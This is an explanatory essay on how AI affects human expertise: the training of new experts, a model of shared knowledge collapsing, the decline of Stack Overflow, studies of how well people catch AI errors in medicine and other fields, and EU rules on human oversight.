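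A society can train too many experts or too few. If it trains lawyers who turn out not to be needed, they lose years to training and the money spent teaching them is wasted. If it stops training them and AI still needs expert supervision in 2040, it cannot quickly train replacements, because new experts learn from old ones and many of those will have retired. A firm deciding whether to hire one more associate has little reason to consider that risk, since most of the harm would fall on others.

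That is an argument for sharing the cost of training more widely. Kim writes that trainees could agree to lower pay for a long period after training, or that governments could offer grants and loans. The first option is hard to enforce because, as Becker noted, trained people can leave. Silicon Continent cites Singapore's public SkillsFuture scheme, which already refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement. A subsidy like this can make a firm willing to hire a trainee whose routine work is no longer worth much, but it doesn't determine who will teach them or what work they will learn from.

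## Can society lose knowledge while individual decisions improve?

Subsidised training can keep know-how passing from one person to the next, but professionals also rely on knowledge that communities build up in textbooks, case reports and online forums. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a mathematical model, with no new data, to show how AI could erode that shared knowledge while giving each person better advice.

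### Shared knowledge as a by-product

In the model, a good decision combines two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works or how bonds differ from shares, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms or one investor's retirement plans, concerns a single case. Each makes the other more valuable. For example, a precise list of symptoms is of little use to a doctor who misunderstands the disease.

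People often learn something useful to themselves and something useful to others at the same time. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug learns how to repair their own system, and also learns something about the software that would help other engineers. The engineer gets paid for the repair but gains almost nothing from writing up the lesson on a public forum, even though it helps strangers. Economists call an unpaid benefit like this an externality, and people tend to produce too little of it. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the ability to catch AI's mistakes, which also benefits people who did not practise to develop it.

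When an AI recommends a repair for a particular system, the engineer loses the main reason to investigate. The engineer is better off, but nobody learns the general lesson an investigation could have taught.

### The model in equations

Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge as precision, which is high when estimates are usually close to the truth. (It equals one divided by the variance of the error.) General knowledge has precision X, which changes from one period to the next:

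1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λG × E(t)) + Σ².

E is the total learning effort of everyone in a community, and λG is how much each unit of effort adds to general knowledge. Σ² is how much the world changes between periods, for example because new diseases or new software appear. General knowledge becomes more precise with effort and less precise as the world changes. In the model, knowledge decays only by going out of date, not by being forgotten, so a field in which nothing changed would lose none.

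A person's knowledge of their own case has precision

Y = 1/σ² + λI × e + τ.

Here 1/σ² is what the person knows at the start, λI × e is what they learn through their own effort e, and τ is what the AI adds, which is higher for a more accurate AI.

An estimate is good enough if it falls within one unit of the truth. If errors follow a bell curve, an estimate with precision p has a chance of G(p) = 2Φ(√p) − 1 of being good enough, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. When all the value comes from combining the two kinds of knowledge, a decision succeeds only if both estimates are good enough, so its chance of success is G(X) × G(Y).

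Effort costs e^α/α. People increase it until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

G(X) × λI × g(Y) = e^(α−1).

The left side is the reward for a little more effort, and g(Y) is how much a little more precision raises the chance of getting one's own case right. AI lowers effort because g falls as Y rises. Someone who is already right 92% of the time gains little from investigating further. General knowledge raises effort because understanding one's own case helps only if the general knowledge is right too. λG does not appear in the equation because one person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect their own decisions.

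### An example of collapse

This example uses invented numbers: α = 1.2, λI = 4, σ² = 1, Σ² = 0.1, and λG times the size of the community = 10. Without AI, the precision of general knowledge settles at about X = 2.59 and effort at about e = 0.09. Each period, people's effort adds 0.9 to that precision, just enough to offset the changes in the world. People get the general part right 89% of the time and their own case right 76% of the time, so 67.5% of decisions succeed.

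Then an AI with τ = 2 arrives. People get their own case right 92% of the time with hardly any effort, and 82% of decisions succeed. But the reward for a little more effort has fallen by 70%, so people cut their effort by 99.8%, and almost nobody adds to general knowledge any more. The success rate falls to 78% in the second period, then to 74%, 71%, 68% and 65%. By the sixth period, people make worse decisions than they did before AI, although the effort they save keeps them better off overall for another two periods. After 20 periods, about 44% of decisions succeed, and X is still falling towards zero.

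Everyone in the example acts sensibly throughout. Someone who gave up AI would only make worse decisions, because one person cannot rebuild general knowledge.

A less accurate AI helps less at first and does less damage later:

| AI accuracy (τ) | Successful decisions when AI arrives | Successful decisions in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 53% |
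| 2 | 82% | falls towards 0% |

The tipping point is at about τ = 0.55. General knowledge settles at a lower level if τ is below this point and falls to zero if τ is above it. The model's periods have no set length, so it is unclear whether such a decline would take years or generations.

### What collapse depends on

Knowledge can get trapped at zero only if people cut their effort sharply when the reward for it falls. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in effort for a 1% change in reward. In the model, the elasticity equals 1/(α − 1), which is 5 in the example. The trap exists only when the elasticity is above 4.

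The number 4 comes from the case where X is very small. The effort needed to stop X shrinking is then proportional to X². The reward for effort is proportional to √X, so with an elasticity of ε, actual effort is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, actual effort falls faster than the effort needed as X falls, so knowledge that is already scarce keeps shrinking. The exact threshold depends on mathematical choices such as the bell-shaped errors.

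With an elasticity below 4, general knowledge recovers from any starting point above zero. More accurate AI still lowers the level at which knowledge settles, and that level approaches zero as accuracy increases without limit. With an elasticity above 4, the starting point also matters. In the example, a community without AI can recover from an X of about 0.001, but with τ = 0.5 it needs to start above about 0.17.

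Nobody has measured this elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, expect it to vary widely between occupations, because licensing, legal liability and reputation keep doctors and lawyers learning even when a machine answers well. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise think compulsory medical training makes effort less elastic. The Chinese pupils who took up AI cut their homework time by 30%, far less than the near-total withdrawal in the example. Their elasticity can't be calculated, though, because nobody knows how much their reward for effort had fallen.

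Pooling knowledge makes collapse less likely. When more people share what they learn, the same effort per person adds more to general knowledge, which makes effort more worthwhile. In the example, pooling ten times as much would raise the tipping point from 0.55 to about 1.15, but avoiding collapse with an AI at τ = 2 would require pooling about 190 times as much.

AI could also improve pooling, for instance by helping an engineer turn a one-off repair into public documentation. In an extension of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues let pooling grow with AI accuracy. General knowledge still vanishes as accuracy increases without limit, unless pooling grows fast enough. With α = 1.2, pooling would have to grow about twelvefold for each extra unit of τ. Who does the pooling may matter too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, presents a separate model in which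 replacing specialised local AI systems with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect.

### Should governments limit the accuracy of AI?

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator make AI's personalised advice less accurate by adding random noise, which they call garbling. If general knowledge had already fallen too far, the regulator would first block the advice completely until knowledge recovered, then allow it up to a permanent cap.

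For the fragile community in the example, the best cap is about τ = 0.1, which is close to a ban. With an AI that weak, people who make no effort get their own case right only 71% of the time, compared with 68% without AI. Even counting the effort they save, they are barely better off than with no AI.

The case for a moratorium also depends on how Acemoglu and colleagues measure welfare over time. They average it over an unlimited future, so losses in any finite period count for nothing. A patient who received worse treatment during a ten-year moratorium would have good reason to count those losses.

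Kallel and El Louadi think a general cap on accuracy is politically unworkable. No company wants to make its product worse, a country that acted alone would put its firms at a disadvantage, and accuracy has too many dimensions for a treaty to define easily. They consider it more realistic to set rules for particular professions or require warnings like those on medicines.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* favours better pooling of knowledge, which raises welfare in its model and has no downside there. Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that markets already reward private prediction but neglect the work of checking and sharing knowledge. He wants universities, public agencies and other institutions to reward people for that work. Unlike a cap on AI accuracy, this would not require anyone to withhold good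 advice, but somebody would have to pay for it.

### People who teach and machines that discover

Everyone in the model is identical, lives for one period and learns only to solve their own problem. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that human communities also contain older people whose main contribution is passing on knowledge. She cites anthropological research finding that roughly a third of adult women in every population studied are past childbearing age and still productive. In a profession, the equivalent would be senior people who write the textbooks and correct the juniors, and they would still have a reason to teach when AI solves the juniors' problems.

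Robbins is right that this changes the mathematics. A steady supply of general knowledge, S, that does not depend on learners' effort turns the first equation into

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λG × E(t) + S) + Σ².

General knowledge can then no longer fall to zero, and in the example even a modest supply makes a large difference. If AI has an accuracy of τ = 2 and S is about 0.18 (a fifth of what people's effort added each period before AI), success settles at 67.5%, the same as before AI. If S is 0.9, which replaces all of the lost contribution, success stays at 82%.

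Older experts are less certain to keep supplying S. Today's teachers were once novices, and in Ide's model of junior work, automation leaves the next generation with weaker teachers. Volunteers can also leave. *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland spent 17 months following 24,304 contributors to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Those with the highest reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. They are probably the site's closest equivalent to Robbins's grandmothers, though some may have left because there were fewer questions to answer.

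AI could itself supply general knowledge, but the basic model assumes that it adds none. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the model's most vulnerable assumption. They point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures biologists everywhere can use. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI systems have also found faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) and have proved theorems with the help of software that checks each step.

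Acemoglu and colleagues allow for such discoveries in an extension on synthetic data, which AI generates without human effort. The extension uses the same equation, with S coming from AI. They expect it to apply best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and games. Where checking is slow or expensive, AI that learns from its own output may only repeat its errors. A new proof is therefore weak evidence that AI could keep knowledge of medicine or contract law up to date.

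In the extension, a more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge if S is held fixed. But AI systems that give better advice may also discover more. Kallel and El Louadi add a term that lets AI's contribution depend on its accuracy, and general knowledge can then rise as AI improves. However, a discovery adds little to people's decisions until they can understand or apply it.

X is also a single number, so it cannot represent new kinds of knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that people may lose facts and routine procedures while getting better at framing problems and evaluating machine output. Whether these skills do improve is an empirical question that a model with only one kind of general knowledge cannot help answer.

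### What happened to Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

The best evidence that people share less comes from Stack Overflow. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, reports monthly counts of new questions from the site's public data:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
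| September 2026 | 969 |

AI did not cause all of this decline. The number of questions had almost halved before ChatGPT came out, and many programmers blame moderators who quickly closed questions and were harsh with beginners. To isolate the effect of ChatGPT, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Kallel and El Louadi report that this comparison showed questions fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. Nobody has similarly separated the causes of the much larger fall since then, though AI is the obvious candidate.

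Stack Overflow disputes that knowledge is disappearing. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company said that 64% of developers in its latest survey visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also report asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI's answers. Fewer simple questions are not necessarily a loss, since many had been asked before. But with only 969 questions in a month, there cannot be many advanced ones, and people who visit to check an answer add nothing to the site unless they also post.

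Wikipedia shows a similar but less thoroughly documented pattern. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study, which two of them co-wrote, that found people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Less writing could reduce general knowledge, especially on subjects that change quickly, but less reading alone would not, because the articles are still there.

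These findings fit the claim that AI reduces public contributions, but the knowledge may have moved rather than disappeared. Programmers still solve problems in private chats and company wikis. Cornelißen describes five colleagues on a team who separately ask an AI the same question, get slightly different answers, and leave no record for the next person. AI companies may be able to learn from some of those conversations, but other programmers cannot look them up.

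The model also predicts that people will eventually make worse decisions, and neither website's figures can show that. Kallel and El Louadi further predict that if AI relies on what people share, its answers should get worse where people have largely stopped sharing. So far, the opposite has happened in programming. Questions on Stack Overflow have fallen by 99% since ChatGPT's release, while AI has become much better at writing software. Old answers, published code and automatic tests may be enough to train it.

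New software libraries would be a better test, because AI cannot have learned about them from old answers. Researchers could compare libraries of similar age and complexity, some whose users still discuss problems in public and others whose users mostly ask AI in private. If AI handled both groups equally well for several years, programming, at least, would not seem to depend on public discussion as the prediction requires.

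## Can people still judge work that AI has done?

Many people expect most professionals to judge work that AI has done, as programmers already do when they check an AI's answer on Stack Overflow. Margondai and colleagues favour this shift towards specifying and verifying work, though they find it barely visible in employment data. Even heavy users of AI report it only sometimes. In August 2026, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues asked developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they could not do before (*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, 2026). Of 331 answers, 45% described familiar work done faster, and 12% described new work such as directing AI agents and setting standards for their output.

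### When checking removes errors and when it adds them

Suppose an AI gets a share ε of its answers wrong. A checker corrects a share d of those errors, but also wrongly overturns a share f of the correct answers. The error that remains is

ε(1 − d) + (1 − ε)f.

The first part is the errors the checker missed, and the second is the errors the checker introduced. Take a checker who catches 60% of errors and overturns 1% of correct answers. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, checking cuts the error rate to about 3%. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the same checker raises it to about 1.4%, because there are now 99 correct answers to spoil for every wrong one. Checking reduces errors only when

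ε > f/(f + d),

which is about 1.6% in this example. A checker whose ability never changes can therefore go from useful to harmful as the AI improves.

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but they rarely are. If the AI's error rate is 1%, checking still reduces total harm when each error it catches would have done more than about 1.65 times as much harm as each error it introduces. The harm from a missed cancer, for example, would easily exceed that multiple of the harm from an unnecessary second scan.

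Checking only the doubtful cases also helps. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time, and someone can identify the tenth of its answers that contains half of its errors. The AI is wrong 5% of the time in that group, and checking only that group lowers the overall error rate to about 0.8%. In the Swedish mammography trial, the AI's risk scores similarly determined how many radiologists read each image.

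People also tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, so improving an AI can make people worse at catching the errors it still makes. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Bainbridge's plant operators had the same difficulty watching displays on which almost nothing happened.

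### Are people and AI better together than apart?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

People working with AI did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. One team ran the same experiment with different tasks. On photographs of birds, the AI alone got 73% right, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone also got 73% right, but people alone got 55%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know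 when to trust themselves over the AI.

Most of those experiments predate current models, and many used simple classifiers. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update covering only generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) draws on 420 papers and finds much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (by 0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone.

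The comparison is harsh because it assumes that an employer knows in advance which of the two will do better. The update is also an example of the problem it studies, because AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. They call this a sanity check and say larger, independent audits are needed.

The best-known case of people adding nothing to an AI's work comes from medicine. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors decided what to ask the model, so they were not strictly checking its work,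 and the researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave it when it worked alone.

Later trials have found better results when doctors and AI work together. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) built a version of GPT-4 designed to work through a case with the doctor. Doctors scored 85% or 82%, depending on which of two ways they used it, compared with 75% for those with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

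In a kidney medicine trial, the remaining gap came mainly from doctors rejecting good advice, which is the f in the formula. In Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues' *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), doctors in one group gave their own diagnoses, saw fixed suggestions from GPT-5, and could then revise. They included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Doctors accepted GPT-5's correction in only 85 of the 178 cases where they were initially wrong and GPT-5 was right. Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

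These results don't show that hospitals should remove the doctor, because the cases were tidy written summaries and a person had already decided which facts to include. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies in which language models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often as tasks became more realistic and clinicians more experienced.

### What people do with wrong advice

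Greengrass divides automation bias into commission, in which a person abandons a correct judgement because of wrong advice, and omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. Sánchez describes a severe case of omission in an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% when they had the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many of these cancers.

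Training in how AI works does not reliably stop people from following its bad advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Researchers gave half of them a language model's unaltered suggestions, and the other half suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. The doctors given the planted errors reasoned less accurately. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The problem is also not limited to AI, since the same bad advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally when researchers attributed it to a human expert.

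Some psychologists nevertheless think chatbots encourage a deeper kind of reliance. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts the AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. They tested for it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many say ten cents, but the answer is five.

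In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles either alone or with a chatbot they could consult. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. People who consulted it followed 79.8% of its wrong answers. They were also more confident than people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

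The 79.8% figure makes surrender look more common than it was. More than half of people's unaided answers were also wrong, and many who followed the chatbot would presumably have made the same mistake without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of harm, because the researchers chose at random when the chatbot would be wrong. It is also reasonable to trust a chatbot that is usually right, and nobody had told participants that this one was set up to give some wrong answers.

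People can do better with incentives and feedback. In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of money from that of feedback, and in most workplaces people can't find out within seconds whether a decision was correct.

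A good checker must also be able to leave a question open and pass it to someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people said "I don't know" less often when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. The AI in that study was almost always wrong, and it is unclear whether the effect is as large with a reliable system.

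Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence is self-reported. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own skill reported more. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least sometimes, for example against other websites. Neither survey measured how many errors people caught, and people who consider themselves careful may still miss errors.

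### Does checking take the skill of doing?

Recognising a right answer can be easier than producing one. A person who can't cut a key can still check whether it opens a lock. The kidney doctors accepted 85 correct diagnoses that they had failed to reach themselves, though some may have recognised the answer and others may have deferred to the AI.

The clearest comparison of more and less skilled checkers is a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described by Sánchez. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference, with the least experienced radiologists rating 79.7% of the images correctly and the most experienced 82.3%. When it was wrong,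 the least experienced rated 19.8% correctly and the most experienced 45.5%. A hospital that looked only at cases the AI got right would have missed how much better the most experienced radiologists were at catching its mistakes.

Putting these results into the formula shows how often an AI must be wrong before each group of checkers would reduce its errors. The table adds figures from *EduPanel* (2026), which planted errors in an AI's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with the assessments.

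| Checkers | Errors caught (d) | Correct answers overturned (f) | Checking helps if the AI is wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least experienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 51% of the time |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 25% | 19% | 43% |
| Most experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Puzzle solvers without pay or feedback | 20% | 12% | 38% |
| Puzzle solvers with pay and feedback | 42% | 8% | 16% |
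| Teaching experts | 44% | 10% | 19% |

These thresholds come from particular experiments and shouldn't be applied to a working clinic. The mammography scale has neighbouring categories, so some of the radiologists' errors were minor. The puzzle solvers chose when to consult the chatbot, and probably did so when they were least sure. The teaching experts' figures assume that they would have acted on every disagreement, but they rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's. Even so, few organisations would rely on an AI that was wrong a quarter of the time, and most of these checkers would have worsened the results of a much more accurate AI.

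Other comparisons also favour skill, but less clearly. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again after seeing an AI's suggestions. Senior doctors' accuracy rose from 59% to 83%, and intermediate doctors' accuracy rose from 42% to 69%. Both groups gained about equally, so the AI did not close the gap between them. Part of the gain may have come from seeing the cases a second time. In the kidney trial, the benefit of AI did not differ detectably with experience or specialty, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference.

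Beginners can also do well with AI even when they can't check its answers. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with AI named the correct disease 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% without it. For one rare disease, the figures were 85% and 0%. Since none of the students working alone identified that disease, those with AI were probably just accepting its answer, and would have been just as likely to accept a wrong one.

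An explanation from the AI is a poor substitute for skill. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to verify AI answers drawn from documents. Some got the whole document, some got passages a search tool had picked out, and some got an AI-written explanation. The passages and the explanations both saved time, but people with explanations relied more on the AI's answers and missed more of its errors. Readers can judge a passage from the source for themselves, whereas an explanation is more AI output and, as Greengrass points out, needs checking too.

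None of these studies follows the same people to see whether they get worse at checking work as their own skill fades. Experienced radiologists differ from juniors in age, confidence and standing as well as in practice, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of practice. A better test would be to train one group of newcomers to do a task by hand and another only to review an AI's work, then ask both to find the same planted errors. Choudhuri and colleagues warn of developers becoming "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge, but their survey didn't measure judgement. The closest experimental evidence is the programming trial at Anthropic, where people who had learned a new library with AI did worst on questions about finding faults in code.

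### Work that a machine can check

Some work hardly needs a human checker. AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. That was enough for a silver medal. Margondai and colleagues note that experts first had to translate the problems into formal language.

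For errors of logic, a checker like this has a d close to 100% and an f close to zero, and its accuracy doesn't drop as it checks more work. Nobody has to trust AlphaProof or be able to find the proof themselves. Mathematicians do have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one they meant, because a proof built on a wrong definition could pass every check and prove something else. This takes much less work than reading the proof, but it requires someone who knows the subject. A certificate also doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

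Few professions have anything like Lean. Programmers can run automatic tests, but these catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. A doctor may learn from a biopsy whether a diagnosis was right. An employer almost never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, so nobody can catch or count the mistaken rejections. A second AI can check the first one's work, as one did in the update by Vaccaro and colleagues, but they note that models from different companies may still make similar mistakes.

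When checking stays slow, it limits how much AI can speed up the whole job. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a study in which programmers spent the largest share of their time verifying the AI's suggestions. In another study they cite, developers who adopted the AI coding tool Cursor worked faster at first, but their code also became more complex and set off more warnings from automatic checks, which contributed to a later slowdown.

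The risk of missing errors grows when unchecked work piles up and people hurry through it. Suppose an AI's error rate halves but the team now produces four times as much with it. If the checkers catch the same share of errors as before, twice as many get through. If they also have less time for each item, the share they catch will probably fall.

### What the law assumes

European law relies heavily on human checkers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These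 duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each caught 60% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 84%. But both see the same suggestion, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

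Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but they can then usually demand that a human intervene. Because the right covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, organisations have a reason to add a person who approves whatever the machine recommends. European regulators have said that such token involvement does not count. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

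Outsiders can't easily tell whether a person's involvement is more than token, and the person may not know either. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters who use generative AI. The recruiters generally believed they had the final say, but AI was helping to write the job requirements, design the interview questions and summarise what candidates had said. A recruiter who reads only the summary can't correct its omissions. The sample is small, and the study relied on recruiters' descriptions of their work. It didn't test whether they would have chosen differently without AI.

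Some failures are invisible to any individual overseer, however skilled. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers did, they found that it missed two thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time and had no way to see the overall pattern.

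Critics argue that an overseer in this position mainly serves to absorb the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had neglected her job, but people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always drives correctly. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, but may also be liable for ignoring a correct one.

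The legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to use. He recommended that agencies be required to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

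The error formula leaves out some reasons to keep a human overseer. An overseer can stop a system that fails badly in a way nobody foresaw, and gives people affected by a decision someone to appeal to. Whether people should decide even when they are less accurate is a separate question. But if a law relies on overseers to catch errors, someone has to check whether they do. Airports already test their security staff by inserting images of fake weapons among the real X-rays. Hospitals and employers could similarly plant known errors among an AI's outputs, then record how many their staff catch and how many correct answers they overturn. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 explicitly requires such tests.

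## Is there a core of human capacity that should stay central?

Some people would keep a human in charge of certain decisions even if a machine made them more accurately. They often argue that a core of human capacity should stay central. This can mean that machines can't do the job, that people must be able to do it to remain safe and free, or that people ought to do it themselves however good the machine is.

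A proposal to let AI sentence burglars could face all three objections. The AI might misread unusual cases. Citizens who couldn't understand or overturn its sentences would be at the mercy of whoever ran it. And someone about to lose their liberty may deserve to have another person decide. Making the AI more accurate would address only the objection about unusual cases.

### What machines cannot do

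The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), Autor used this idea to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Programmers had to spell out every step of a task, so computers displaced clerks and assembly workers, who followed set procedures, but not cleaners or managers, who rely on tacit knowledge.

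Machine learning avoids this obstacle because a program can learn to recognise faces from labelled photographs without anybody stating a rule. Autor was cautious about that possibility in 2014. Ten years later he wrote that AI had reversed the old pattern, since it acquires tacit knowledge well but is unreliable with facts and rules. AI still can't learn some tacit knowledge because nobody has recorded examples of it. For example, documents contain little evidence of how a law partner senses that an old client is bluffing. AI will be able to learn more of this knowledge if firms start recording every meeting.

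The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that AI researchers were wrong to treat intelligence as rule-following. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described five stages between novice and expert. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor gives, while an experienced driver does it by the sound of the engine, without thinking. They argued that experts who have to state their rules fall back on the kind beginners use, so a program built from those rules performs like a beginner.

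This was a good criticism of the AI of the time, but it did not establish a lasting limit. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, without anything like a grandmaster's intuition. The Dreyfus brothers' stages are more useful as an account of how people become experts, which a machine's success does not change.

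Wood and Rebera (2026) make a similar argument about ethics in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They say that good people see what a situation calls for in a way that can't be reduced to rules. If it could, developers would probably have built those rules into their systems already. A military targeting system might correctly identify enemy soldiers who are lawful targets, yet miss a reason to spare them. George Orwell, for example, wrote that during the Spanish Civil War he did not shoot at an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers, because the man was so visibly a fellow creature.

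Wood and Rebera's inference has the same gap as Autor's early argument, since machines can now learn things nobody has codified. A current language model could probably explain why Orwell held his fire, though that wouldn't show that a weapon running the model would hold its fire too. Their claim that only people can bear moral responsibility is stronger, because better performance alone would not make a machine responsible.

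### Do the lists of human strengths hold up?

Loaiza and Rigobon (2025), of MIT's Sloan School of Management, start from what people are good at instead of what machines can do. Their list, which MIT Sloan sets out under the acronym EPOCH, has five groups of capabilities:

- empathy and emotional intelligence
- presence, networking and connectedness
- opinion, judgement and ethics
- creativity and imagination
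- hope, vision and leadership

They use the list to score how much a task depends on people, and use that score to judge whether technology is likely to automate an occupation or make its workers more productive.

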